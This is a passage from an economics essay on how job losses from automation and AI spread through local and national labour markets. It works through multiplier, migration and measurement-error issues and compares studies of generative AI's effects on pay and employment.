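Most multiplier studies average over growing and shrinking cities, but mass layoffs are closer to what AI might do to a large office. In *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2017) studied 62 cases in West Germany between 1981 and 2004 in which a plant in the tradable sector cut at least 500 jobs. The average layoff eliminated about 1,700 jobs, or 1.9% of employment in the district. The researchers matched each district with another that had similar industries, worker ages and skills over the previous four years, excluding nearby districts that the layoff might also have affected.

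Before the layoffs, employment had grown at similar rates in the affected districts and the comparison districts. Four years afterward, it was 3.7% lower in the affected districts. Other firms there had lost 1.4% of their jobs. Those losses did not begin until a year after the layoffs, so a regional slump is an unlikely cause.

Service employment fell by 1.4%. Services made up 54% of local jobs, so this was a loss of 0.76% of all jobs. Gathmann and colleagues divide that by the initial 1.9% job loss to get a multiplier of 0.4. But other tradable firms had also cut jobs by then. Total tradable employment was down 7.4%, or about 3.4% of all local jobs. Dividing by that figure gives a multiplier of about 0.2, which is closer to Moretti's definition.

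The largest losses, about 5%, were at other firms in the same broad industry as the plant, so lost household spending was not the main problem. Gathmann and colleagues think these firms became less productive because they had benefited from being near one another, for example by sharing knowledge or a pool of skilled workers.

Average local pay did not fall for long. Either workers left instead of accepting less, or employers could not or would not cut wages. The averages cover the whole district, so barbers' pay could have fallen without changing them much. They are still some of the best evidence that job losses can spread through a local economy without a general fall in wages.

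In other layoff studies, the estimated spillover varies in size and even direction. Celli and coauthors (2022) found a multiplier near zero in Italy. Vom Berge and Schmillen (2023), in *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment*, found that spillovers in Germany softened the job losses, as would happen if neighboring firms hired some of the displaced workers. Gathmann and colleagues attribute the lack of harmful spillovers in an earlier version of that study to the smaller layoffs it examined. That is plausible, since a few dozen people can find new jobs more easily than 1,700 can.

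### From 1,000 office jobs to a barber's pay

Suppose the hypothetical city loses 1,000 claims jobs and has 50,000 jobs in local services. The effect on pay depends on the multiplier and on the labor supply elasticity, here the percentage of service workers who leave local service jobs when pay falls by 1%:

fall in pay = % fall in service jobs ÷ labor supply elasticity

| | Low multiplier (0.4) | High multiplier (1.6) |
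|---|---|---|
| Service jobs lost | 400 | 1,600 |
| Share of service jobs | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Fall in pay, elasticity of 2 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Fall in pay, elasticity of 8 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

All four wage effects are smaller than 2.2%, the minimum detectable effect in a study with a standard error of 0.8%.

The low multiplier fits household budgets better. If each claims worker earned $75,000 and spent 40% of it on local services, losing all 1,000 incomes would cut the city's service sales by $30 million, or 375 jobs at $80,000 of sales per job. If all 1,000 find other local work at $55,000, the loss is 100 jobs. To lose 1,600 jobs, service businesses would have to lose $128 million in sales, more than the claims workers earned in total. The losses beyond the claims workers' own spending cuts would have to come from the insurers buying less locally, from service workers cutting their spending in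 turn, or from people leaving the city.

### Why robots and imports moved people differently

*Local Shocks and Internal Migration* (Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, 2022) compared how robots and Chinese imports affected the population of 722 US commuting zones between 1990 and 2015. Both reduced manufacturing employment, but only robots reduced population growth. One more robot per thousand workers lowered growth by 0.78 percentage points a decade; average growth was 9.3%.

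Faber and colleagues trace the difference to jobs outside manufacturing. Robots also reduced employment in retail, business services and professional services, while Chinese imports, if anything, increased employment outside the factories. Many of the affected service jobs would have gone to college-educated people, who move more readily. When employment among people with some college education fell by 1%, their local population fell by 0.60%, compared with 0.27% for people with less education. Robots slowed population growth only in zones where neighboring zones had many educated residents who might otherwise have moved in.

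The population grew more slowly because fewer people arrived, not because more left, so a study that followed only residents who moved away would have missed most of the response. House prices also fell, by about 3.5% for each additional robot per thousand workers. This matters for measuring losses, because a barber whose pay falls by 1% loses almost no real pay if rent takes a third of the barber's budget and falls by 3%.

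These estimates are sensitive to earlier trends. Controlling for population growth between 1970 and 1990 halved the estimated effect of robots. Kovak (2025) warns that such trends are widespread in migration research, even where pay and employment show no earlier differences. Wasser and Wozniak (2026) compared several kinds of local shock on a consistent basis and also found little migration after trade shocks, but substantial migration after broader changes in labor demand. AI affects many occupations, so it may resemble these broader changes more than it resembles Chinese imports.

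Migration also takes time. Foschi and coauthors (2025) found that when regional demand for labor rises, employment at first grows mostly because unemployment falls. After five years, population change explains about 60% of the gain. If the same pattern holds when demand falls, AI's early local effects should appear more in unemployment than in migration.

### How migration spreads a loss and hides it

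Take two cities with 100,000 workers each. AI would lower pay by 4% in the first and leave the second alone if nobody moved. Now 3,000 workers move from the first city to the second, and employers hire 2% more people for every 1% that pay falls:

| | Nobody moves | 3,000 people move |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in the exposed city | −4% | −2.5% |
| Pay in the other city | 0% | −1.5% |
| Gap between them | −4% | −1% |
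| Average of the two | −2% | −2% |

The average loss is the same, but three-quarters of the gap has disappeared. The result would be the same if 3,000 people who had planned to move to the exposed city stayed where they were. In reality, newcomers also spend money, which would offset some of the fall in the second city.

Migration can also hide a loss by changing who is left. In Germany, young people were the most likely to leave a district after a mass layoff or to stay away from it. Four years after the layoff, local employment had fallen by 3.7%, but people who had worked in the district beforehand were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to have a job anywhere. Those over 50, who rarely moved, were 3.4 points less likely. A researcher who tracked only local employment would overstate the harm to most of the district's original workers.

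### Why people can seem not to move

To find out whether people move in response to a shock, researchers usually relate each place's population growth to its own exposure. They often find almost no relationship and conclude that people are immobile. Borusyak, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2023), in *Understanding Migration Responses to Local Shocks*, show that this conclusion can be wrong, because people also consider conditions in the places they might move to. In their model, approximately:

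population change = responsiveness × migrant share × (local shock − average shock in linked places)

Responsiveness is higher when people move readily for better pay, and lower when employers hire many more people as pay falls. The average gives the most weight to places that exchange the most migrants with this one.

Suppose responsiveness is 2, migrants are 10% of a place's population, and demand for labor there falls by 5%. If linked places are unaffected, the population falls by 2 × 10% × 5%, or 1%. If demand in the linked places falls by 4%, the population falls by only 0.2%. People are equally willing to move in both cases, but in the second they have nowhere much better to go. In simulations based on Brazilian employment records, when changing industry was also difficult, the usual regression missed about half the movement caused by industry-wide shocks.

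Wage regressions are less vulnerable to distortion from migration. If population growth is nearly unrelated to local exposure, migration barely distorts the estimated effect of that exposure on local wages. A researcher should therefore run the population regression first, as a check on the wage estimate and not as a measure of mobility. If population does respond to exposure, as it did with robots, the wage regression needs to control for conditions in other places.

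### Adding the neighbors' exposure

The extended regression for barbers is:

change in pay = a × local exposure + b × linked exposure + controls + everything else

Suppose 60% of a town's migrants come from or go to a city with an exposure of 0.40, and the other 40% come from or go to a city with an exposure of 0.25. Weighting each city's exposure by its share of migrants gives the town a linked exposure of 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.34. The shares should be calculated from moves made before ChatGPT's release. One source is US tax records, which Faber and colleagues used to count moves between counties.

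If a is −1% and b is −0.5% for each 0.1 of exposure, then 0.1 more exposure in the town alone lowers barbers' pay by 1%. If exposure also rises by 0.1 in the linked cities, the total drop is 1.5%. This total leaves out any effect AI has on the whole country at once.

The right weights depend on how the spillover spreads. Lost spending seems to stay very local. *Localised Employment Spillovers* (Laws, 2020) found that the job losses around mass layoffs in the United Kingdom halved with about every kilometer of distance and were strongest in firms serving local customers. Gathmann and colleagues found little effect on neighboring districts. Migration reaches much farther, and robots seem to have discouraged people from moving in from both less and more than 300 miles away. A researcher might therefore use commuting patterns to trace spending, and migration patterns to trace competition for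 jobs.

Linked places often have similar exposure to AI automation, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a place's own exposure from the effect of exposure in the places linked to it. If San Jose and San Francisco always have nearly the same exposure, researchers can't tell from their data which city's exposure lowered barbers' pay.

### Spillovers created by measurement error

A regression can also show a spillover that doesn't exist. *Estimating General Equilibrium Spillovers of Large-Scale Shocks* (Huber 2021) examines regressions that include each firm's own exposure and the average exposure of the other firms in its region. The same method can be applied to workers in a city. Random errors make each worker's exposure score unreliable, but they largely cancel out in the city average. The average therefore contains information about the worker's true exposure that the worker's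 own score lacks, so the regression counts part of the direct effect as a spillover.

With random errors and many workers in each city, the false spillover is:

false spillover = true direct effect × share of the variation in scores within cities that is error

If ten points of exposure lower a worker's own pay by 2% and have no spillover, but half the variation in measured exposure within cities is error, the regression shows a direct effect of −1% and a spillover of −1%. Measurement error usually makes an effect look smaller, so a researcher could easily mistake this result for a cautious estimate.

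Huber also examined the problem in real data from Commerzbank, a German bank that cut lending after heavy losses in the 2008 financial crisis. Firms that borrowed from it grew more slowly, and so did other firms in regions with many of its borrowers. The spillover coefficient was 4.6 times the direct one. When Huber deliberately misclassified 30% of the firms, the ratio rose to 28.4.

If AI affects pay only above some level of exposure, a straight-line regression can count part of that direct effect as a spillover. Leaving out one kind of spillover can also distort the estimate of another. Huber at first found that the effects of Commerzbank's lending cuts spread between firms selling similar products, but this spillover became small and insignificant once the regression allowed for spillovers within regions.

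Studying only barbers, cooks and roofers reduces the danger, because AI has little direct effect on their jobs that could be mistaken for a spillover. Another safeguard is to check for spillovers where they shouldn't exist. In the accurate Commerzbank data, the regional spillover was large among firms that depended on local customers or did a lot of research, and small among the rest. In the misclassified data, it appeared in both groups, which is a warning sign.

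A second measure of exposure can serve as an instrument for the first if their errors are unrelated. Two scores based on the same O*NET task descriptions probably share many errors. A task score and a survey of actual use would be a better pair, though heavy AI use may be a sign of a thriving employer.

### What is different about AI

Many of the workers most exposed to AI earn more than factory workers, so they tend to spend more locally. Suppose a programmer earning $150,000 spends 30% of it on local services, and a clerk earning $45,000 spends 40%. The programmer spends $45,000 locally and the clerk $18,000, so losing one programmer's income costs local businesses as much as losing the incomes of two and a half clerks. Researchers should therefore weight exposure by workers' likely local spending instead of only counting workers.

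Evidence is mixed on whether skilled jobs support more service jobs than other jobs do. Moretti and Thulin (2012) found larger multipliers for skilled and high-tech jobs, and Osman and Kemeny found larger ones for better-paid industries, but van Dijk found no support for a larger effect from skilled jobs in US cities.

Many workers exposed to automation live far from their employer. Exposure should therefore be measured by where people live when studying lost spending, and by where they can work when studying competition for office jobs. If barbers' pay follows exposure by residence but not by workplace, lost spending is the more likely cause.

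Wage effects are also harder to trace in AI hubs such as San Francisco, because AI companies are hiring there while other exposed workers may be losing jobs. Estimates of how much high-tech jobs help local services vary widely. Washington Monthly's *Attracting and Retaining the Skilled* (2013) quotes Moretti's figure of five local jobs for each new innovation job, and the Bay Area Council Economic Institute (2022), part of a business group, puts it at 4.4. Osman and Kemeny's estimate is less than one. According to the Upjohn Institute's *What are realistic job multipliers?*, Bartik and Sotherland found that high-tech jobs have larger multipliers only in places that already have high-tech clusters, as San Francisco does.

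Suppose a hub loses 1,000 office jobs that each supported 0.4 local service jobs, and gains 500 AI jobs that each support 0.9. Local services lose 400 jobs and gain 450, so barbers do slightly better even though AI displaced twice as many people as it employed. A regression on exposure alone would make the displacement look harmless. Controlling for AI companies' local hiring would help, but that hiring needs an instrument too because the companies may choose cities that were already growing. Estimates for roofers need a similar adjustment for data centers, since building them can raise roofers' pay in places with few exposed office workers.

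## From differences between places to a national effect

Comparing wages in San Francisco and Toledo shows only how AI's effect differs between the two cities, because any effect that is the same everywhere cancels out. To estimate AI's effect on the whole country, researchers have to add the effects this comparison leaves out.

### The missing intercept

Suppose half of all workers live in exposed places. These two outcomes would be very different for the country:

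| | Exposed places | Other places | Gap | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises wages everywhere | +1% | +3% | −2 points | +2% |
| AI lowers wages everywhere | −4% | −2% | −2 points | −3% |

A regression of wage changes on exposure gives the same estimate, −2 points, in both cases. The reason is that the wage change AI causes in a place has two parts:

wage change = common effect + local effect × place's exposure

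If exposure is 1 in exposed places and 0 elsewhere, the local effect is −2 points in both rows, while the common effect is +3% in the first and −2% in the second. The regression estimates only the local effect. Its intercept, or constant term, combines the common effect with everything else that affected the whole country, such as inflation or a change in interest rates. Researchers can't tell how much of the intercept is due to AI, even if they add more places to the sample. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

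The national effect uses average exposure, here 0.5:

national effect = common effect + local effect × average exposure

So average wages rise if the common effect is more than 2 × 0.5, or 1%, because the shared gains then outweigh the local losses. A researcher can calculate this break-even point without knowing the common effect.

### Robots: from 0.77% to 0.42%

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the common effect of robots with a model of trade between commuting zones. In the model, each zone makes its own version of every tradable good, which it sells across the country with no shipping costs, and produces services for its own residents. Capital moves freely between zones, but workers do not move.

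The local estimate already includes the losses of barbers and other local service workers. But when car plants in Detroit install robots, cars get cheaper in every zone. The extra profits go to shareholders across the country, who spend some of the money on services near their homes. A zone gets these benefits whether or not it has robots, so they are part of the common effect.

Acemoglu and Restrepo took eight of the model's ten parameters from other research and data. They then solved for the two that made the model reproduce their local estimates: how strongly people's willingness to work responds to pay, and how much the price of robots rises as firms buy more. Finally, they used the model to calculate the effect of robots on the whole country.

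| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Relative to other places | National |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Employment rate | −0.39 points | −0.20 points |
| Jobs per robot | About −6 | −3.3 |

The common effect therefore offsets 0.35 points of the wage loss, a little under half. Someone who would have earned $20 an hour loses about 8 cents an hour instead of 15. The national job loss between 1993 and 2007 is about 400,000, compared with the 756,000 that the local estimate implies. The local estimates for 1990–2014 imply a larger national fall in wages, 0.67% per robot per thousand workers.

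### The assumptions behind the 0.42%

In principle, the assumed cost saving matters most because it determines the size of the gain to be shared. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that a robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over and cuts the cost of those tasks by 30%.

They report that reasonable changes to the main parameters make little difference to the national result. This supports their choice of values but doesn't test the structure of the model. For example, the model leaves out migration, although robots slowed population growth in exposed zones. Migration narrows the wage gap between places without reducing the average loss, so inferring the effect of robots from the narrower gap could understate it, and the true national loss could be larger than 0.42%.

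The model fits the data well in two other respects. It predicts a 136% increase in the number of robots, close to the actual 139%, and it attributes about two-thirds of the fall in local labor demand to services, which is consistent with the employment data. But neither result tests the common effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo don't compare the relevant predictions, a 0.33% rise in productivity in the tradable sector and a 1.87% rise in capital income, with data. They advise more caution about the national estimates than about the local ones.

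### AI adoption from 2010 to 2021

*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) applies the same approach to AI. The study ends in 2021, before ChatGPT, and covers machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and driverless vehicles of the kind used in warehouses. Huang measured the exposure of each of 722 commuting zones with a shift-share index that combines each industry's share of local jobs in 2010 with its AI adoption rate in 2021.

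The adoption rates come from a Census Bureau survey of firms in 47 industries, and Huang assumes that no firm used AI in 2010. Each rate is an average over the five technologies. If 5% of an industry's firms use machine learning and none use the other four, its rate is 1%. The highest rate, in data processing and hosting, was only 6%.

As in the robot study, the instrument uses European data. It combines adoption rates in the European Union with each zone's job shares in 1990, before information technology had spread widely. It predicts US exposure well. Huang also controlled for robots, Chinese imports, routine jobs, the manufacturing share and residents' education, among other things.

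These are the effects of one standard deviation more exposure:

| Outcome | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | −0.98 points | −1.8 to −0.2 points |
| Annual wage income | −2.34% | −4.7% to +0.02% |
| Hourly wage | −1.7% | −4.0% to +0.6% |

A 2.34% loss is $1,170 for someone who would have earned $50,000 a year. The evidence for lost jobs is stronger than the evidence for lower hourly pay, because annual income also falls when people work fewer hours, and the estimated effect on hourly pay could easily be due to chance. The employment result is similar when the study period ends in 2019, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain it.

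The wage result is also less secure than its confidence interval suggests. Huang clustered standard errors by state, which can make them too small in a shift-share study. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their robot estimates with the correction by Borusyak and colleagues and found no systematic difference, but Huang reports no such check. The test for earlier wage trends found no significant relationship between AI exposure and wage growth from 1980 to 2010, but it is weak because its margin of error includes an earlier fall of about 4%.

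Manufacturing and low-skill services, such as shops, transport and restaurants, each account for about 0.7 points of the fall in employment, while other sectors grew slightly. The losses in services look like a spillover from lost local spending, but service firms also adopt AI, so the estimates can't separate the spillover from jobs lost directly to AI.

### A local loss with a national gain

Huang then built a model of the whole country, similar to the one for robots. The main addition is that firms choose whether to pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, and only the most productive ones do. The national results are for one more adopting firm per thousand, a different unit from the standard deviation in the local results. One standard deviation is about 1.3 adopting firms per thousand, so the local wage effect has to be converted before comparing the two:

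| Study and unit | Relative wage effect | National wage effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo: one more robot per thousand workers | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Huang: one more adopting firm per thousand firms | −1.8% | −0.8% to +1.0% |

The two rows still can't be compared, because a robot and a firm that uses AI are different units. What counts as "one adopting firm" also depends on how Huang averages the technologies. When Huang used the most common technology in each industry instead of an average, the estimated employment effect per percentage point of adoption fell by half.

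Huang's range of national wage effects depends mainly on how much AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over. National wages rise if the savings are large enough for the extra spending across the country to outweigh displacement, and fall otherwise. In Huang's main calculation, AI cuts the cost of these tasks by 27% and national wages rise by 1.0%.

A simple example shows how this fits with the local losses. Each additional adopting firm per thousand lowers a zone's wages by 1.8% relative to other zones, and the average zone gains one such firm:

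| Adopting firms gained per thousand | Wage change if the common effect is +2.8% | Wage change if the common effect is +1.0% |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.8% | +1.0% |
| One (national average) | +1.0% | −0.8% |
| Two | −0.8% | −2.6% |

The middle column matches Huang's main result. Wages rise nationally, although they fall in the most exposed zones. In the last column, the local effect is the same, but the common effect is lower, so that the national result matches the bottom of Huang's range. A study comparing places would find the same gap in both cases.

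The lower part of the range seems more likely for the technologies Huang studied. The 27% saving is an average from two experiments with generative AI, in which people finished writing tasks 40% faster and customer service agents worked 15% faster. Huang calls this figure relatively optimistic and notes that it comes from a later kind of AI than the one in the data.

The model's other predictions are hard to believe. In the main calculation, one more firm per thousand adopting AI raises national output by 5.45% and income from profits and capital by almost 30%. At that rate, ten more firms per thousand, or 1% of firms, would raise output by more than 50%, about twice the US economy's actual growth over the period. One reason for caution is that the model's formulas are approximations for small changes. Huang assumes that 0.001% of firms used AI at the start, so adding one firm per thousand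 raises adoption about a hundredfold. Other starting shares still gave national wage gains of 0.7% to 1.0%, but they don't remove the problem.

The robot model also assumes a cost saving of about this size, 30%, but predicts that national wages fall, so the saving can't be the only assumption that determines whether wages rise or fall. A likely reason for the difference is the gain in capital income, which is 1.87% in the robot model and almost 30% in Huang's. Owners spend part of that income on services, which raises demand for workers everywhere. Neither study tests this explanation.

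Huang's study is therefore some evidence that places with more AI adoption lost jobs before 2021, but very weak evidence about whether AI raised or lowered wages nationally.

### Using regional estimates to choose a model

Both studies use regional estimates to choose between national models, an approach that Nakamura and Steinsson (2018) discuss for macroeconomics in general. Suppose one model predicts a wage gap of 1 point between exposed and other places, and a second predicts 2 points. If the measured gap is 2 points, the researcher rejects the first model and uses the second to calculate the national effect.

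Estimating a national effect from differences between places requires a credible regional estimate and a model that includes the main ways places affect one another. This method fails when two models predict the same gap between places but different national effects, as in the first table of this section. *General Equilibrium Effects in Space* (Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito, 2023) quotes a warning from the economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich that the national result depends "heavily, and sometimes non-transparently" on what the researcher puts into the model.

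They also object that the approach usually treats spillovers as the same everywhere, even though a layoff in one city may hurt a supplier in the next county and have no effect a thousand miles away.

### Estimating the links between places

Adão and his coauthors instead estimate how each place's exposure affects the others:

change in a place = direct effect × own exposure + sum of (indirect effect × each other place's exposure)

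In an example with three cities of equal size, only the first is exposed to AI automation. Wages fall by 3% there, by 1% in a second city that sells to it, and not at all in a distant third city. The national loss is (3% + 1% + 0%) ÷ 3, or about 1.3%. A researcher who compared the first city with the second, assuming the second was unaffected, would find a loss of 2% in one city out of three, or about 0.7% nationally. Comparing the second city with the third would show the 1% indirect loss that this estimate misses.

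There are too many links between places to estimate each one separately, since 722 commuting zones give more than 500,000 effects but only 722 outcomes. Adão and colleagues therefore use a trade model to describe all the links with a few parameters, such as how strongly employment responds to wages. If the model describes the links wrongly, part of the shock's effect ends up in the error term and the estimates are biased. The method also requires the shocks to be as good as random across industries.

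Adão and colleagues applied the method to Chinese imports and found that employment and wages grew more slowly in zones near others that faced heavy competition. Zones that bought more of the goods that got cheaper didn't gain jobs or pay relative to other zones. Adding up the direct and indirect effects, they estimate that the country lost about 3 million jobs between 1990 and 2007, roughly ten times as many as earlier models of this kind had predicted. The median real wage changed little once they allowed for cheaper goods, though real wages fell in many zones.

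Links between places can make a local comparison overstate or understate the national loss. Ugolini and Verma (2026) found that trade shocks spread losses to suppliers but also moved demand to less affected regions, where producers expanded. Comparing two cities exaggerates the national loss if an insurer in one loses business to a rival in the other, but understates it if the insurer's supplier in the second city loses business too.

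This method would suit an AI shock that spreads unevenly, for example through insurers' local suppliers. It would be much less useful for measuring the benefits of cheaper insurance sold throughout the country. If every place gains equally, the gain can't be estimated by comparing places, and the result again depends on the model.

### Borrowing evidence from government spending

Wolf (2021), in *The Missing Intercept*, offers a way to estimate the economy-wide effects that comparisons of households or places miss, without relying on one complete model of the economy. The idea, called demand equivalence, is that a fall in household spending should affect the rest of the economy in the same way as an equal cut in government purchases. Economists can therefore use the many existing estimates of the effects of government spending to calculate the missing effects.

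Suppose workers displaced by AI cut their spending by $10 billion. If earlier $10 billion cuts in government purchases lowered national output by $10 billion, other people's spending didn't change, so the missing part is zero. If those earlier cuts lowered output by $15 billion, the missing part is a further $5 billion.

The method is exact only if households and the government buy the same goods and borrow at the same interest rate, and people's willingness to work responds in the same way to both changes in spending. The two changes also need the same timing, financing and central bank response. Wolf applied the method to one-time stimulus checks. Government purchases with similar timing had raised output about one for one, so the missing part was close to zero and the national effect on spending was close to the direct effect on the households that got checks.

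Wolf finds that when the conditions don't hold exactly, the method usually overstates the national response, so researchers can treat the result as an upper limit. This limit is most informative for short-lived changes in spending. It may be less informative for AI, because displaced workers may earn less for years.

A bigger limitation for studying AI is that the method covers only changes in spending. It could help estimate how much displaced workers' lost spending reduces national demand and how much shareholders' extra spending adds to it. But changes in government purchases don't change which tasks software can do, so researchers can't use them to estimate how AI affects production costs or the demand for workers' tasks. They would still need a model for those effects, and another step to estimate how changes in total spending affect wages.

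## What comparisons between occupations show about generative AI

Most of the early evidence on generative AI and pay comes from comparing occupations. Two of the most detailed US studies, both updated in August 2026, seem to reach opposite conclusions. Azar and colleagues found that pay fell in exposed occupations while employment held steady. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment weakened among young workers while base pay hardly changed.

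### Lower pay without fewer jobs

Azar and colleagues studied knowledge industries: information, finance and insurance, real estate, professional services, company management and administrative support. They scored occupations using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and tested whether pay grew more slowly after 2022 in occupations with higher scores. They compared occupations within the same industry and year in the official data, and within the same firm and year in the Revelio data. They also controlled for how often employers had offered remote work in each occupation before ChatGPT.

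To express the result as a percentage, they compared an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th:

change in relative pay = e^(β × (high exposure − low exposure)) − 1

Here β is the estimated effect of exposure on the logarithm of pay. For the official data in 2025, β is −0.083 and the two percentiles are about 0.61 apart, which gives −4.9%. For starting pay in 2026, β is −0.266 and the percentiles are about 0.43 apart, which gives −10.8%. Because the percentiles are closer together in the starting-pay data, the two sources differ more per unit of exposure than these percentages do. Each extra 0.1 of exposure lowers pay by 0.8% in the official data and by 2.6% in the starting-pay data.

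| Outcome | High exposure relative to low exposure |
|---|---|
| Median pay, official data, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Advertised pay, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay in junior positions, 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting pay in mid-level positions, 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting pay in senior positions, 2026 | −1.8% (could be chance) |
| Workers leaving their employer each year | −3.0 points, from about 16% |
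| Workers moving straight to another job | −2.8 points, from about 10% |
| Workers leaving for lasting non-employment | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

Starting pay fell more overall than at any level of seniority. A shift in hiring toward junior positions could explain this, because it would lower the average even if pay for each kind of position stayed the same. The estimates also use different weights and samples, which may account for some of the difference. The figures by seniority are therefore a better guide to how pay changed for a given kind of job.

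Starting pay in junior positions fell for workers in their twenties, in their thirties and over 40, so the fall was not limited to young workers. The estimated fall was largest for those over 40. It was more than twice as large at firms with over 250 employees as at firms with fewer than 50.

The official-data estimate depends heavily on how occupations are weighted. Azar and colleagues gave extra weight to occupations whose exposure was unusual for their type of work and industry. Without this adjustment, the average effect since 2023 shrinks by almost three-quarters, and with another version of the weights it grows by half. Azar and colleagues also grouped the errors by industry, although exposure varies by occupation. An accountant at a bank and one at a consulting firm have the same exposure score and probably similar wage shocks, so the margin of error may be too narrow. The starting-pay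 estimates, which have errors grouped by both firm and occupation, stayed negative in every check.

### Quitting responds less to pay

When workers have good alternatives, an employer that pays badly loses more of them. Economists measure this with the separation elasticity, the percentage by which departures fall when pay rises by 1%. To estimate it, Azar and colleagues needed pay differences that didn't result from high turnover, so they used as an instrument how generously each firm paid people in other occupations.

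In the most exposed fifth of their sample, the elasticity fell from 5.2 before ChatGPT to 2.9 afterward. In a standard model of employers' bargaining power, this determines how far pay falls short of what a worker produces:

(output − pay) ÷ pay = 1 ÷ (2 × separation elasticity)

The gap between what workers produce and what they are paid rises from 9.7% of pay to 17%. For someone who produces $60,000 a year, pay falls from about $54,700 to $51,300, a drop of 6%.

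The same formula implies a 7% fall in pay for the least exposed fifth, where the elasticity started lower and also fell. Taken literally, the formula can't explain why pay fell more in exposed occupations. Azar and colleagues call the calculation an illustration and note that weaker demand for exposed work, choosier employers or difficulty changing occupation could also have made workers less responsive to pay.

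### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by the same exposure ratings and counted full-time workers in ADP's payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%:

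1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%

The 19% is a shortfall relative to less exposed young workers, and the actual decline was 11%. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. The gap among young workers came from slower hiring. Departures also fell, and among young workers they fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure.

The size of the gap may be specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, the gap was only 2 points and could have been due to chance. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most for education, health care and public administration, where changes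 in the survey's population weights explain part of the discrepancy.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, and they checked whether changes in who was employed might be hiding one. Pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs for people of all ages who stayed with the same employer. Starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure for young new hires, but it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older new hires.

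### Why the studies disagree about pay

The employment findings differ mostly because they cover different age groups. Azar and colleagues used official data that combine all ages, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no large loss for all ages combined. In their sample, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% overall. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large loss among them barely changes the total.

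The findings on pay are harder to reconcile. Average base pay responds slowly to changes in starting pay, which would explain why the average looks flat, but not why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no fall in pay among new hires.

Another possible reason is that Revelio estimates much of its starting-pay data, while ADP records what employers pay. But advertised pay, which is not an estimate, also fell by 8.7%, so estimation errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

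Job advertisements have a different problem, because the tasks under a job title can change. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to score the tasks described in 9.4 million US job postings. From the third quarter of 2023, the average posting became less exposed to AI. About half of the decline came from employers advertising different jobs, and almost 40% from changes in the tasks within similar jobs. If an employer removes the more demanding analysis from a financial analyst's job and offers less money, advertised pay for financial analysts falls even though nobody earns less for the same work.

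The studies also differ in whom they compare exposed workers with. Suppose an insurer raises starting pay by 3% for clerks, who are exposed to AI, and by 6% for cleaners, who are not. A nursing home raises it by 3% for care aides, who are also unexposed. Within the insurer, clerks' starting pay falls by about 3% relative to cleaners'. But if most unexposed workers are care aides, comparing all exposed workers with all unexposed ones shows almost no difference in pay growth. Azar and colleagues made the first kind of comparison, in knowledge industries only. The pay results from Brynjolfsson and colleagues are closer to the second kind and cover the whole economy.

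The ADP figures would also miss any cuts in bonuses, commissions and stock, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations.

Researchers could test the most important of these explanations by running the within-firm comparison on new hires in knowledge industries in ADP's data. For now, there is reasonably good evidence that starting pay in exposed knowledge jobs fell relative to other jobs in the same firms, but how far it fell is uncertain.

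### Pay and the value of experience

An average effect near zero can also combine gains in some exposed occupations with losses in others. In February 2026, the Dallas Fed economist Davis compared wage growth in 205 occupations and found no overall relationship with AI exposure (*AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*). The results changed when he accounted for each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn new ones. The premium is under 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket agents and over 100% for lawyers and insurance underwriters.

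| Experience premium | Effect of one standard deviation more exposure on annual wage growth |
|---|---|
| None | −0.28 points |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 points |
| High (90th percentile) | +0.2 points |

Davis suggests that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks but not knowledge gained on the job. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge, while experienced workers have both and can hand the textbook part of their work to AI. This is close to Autor and Thompson's argument that the effect on pay depends on which tasks are automated.

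It also fits the larger falls in junior pay in the Revelio data. But the evidence is indirect, because Davis compared whole occupations rather than junior and senior workers within them. The effects are also small. For an occupation with no experience premium, the slower growth adds up to less than 1% of pay over three years.

### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that the rate increases explain most of the early decline in young workers' employment. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their evidence on timing is worth taking seriously. Job postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. Junior and senior postings fell roughly in parallel. For software engineers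 and customer service workers, almost half of the decline in young workers' employment had happened by June 2023, when few large companies were using generative AI.

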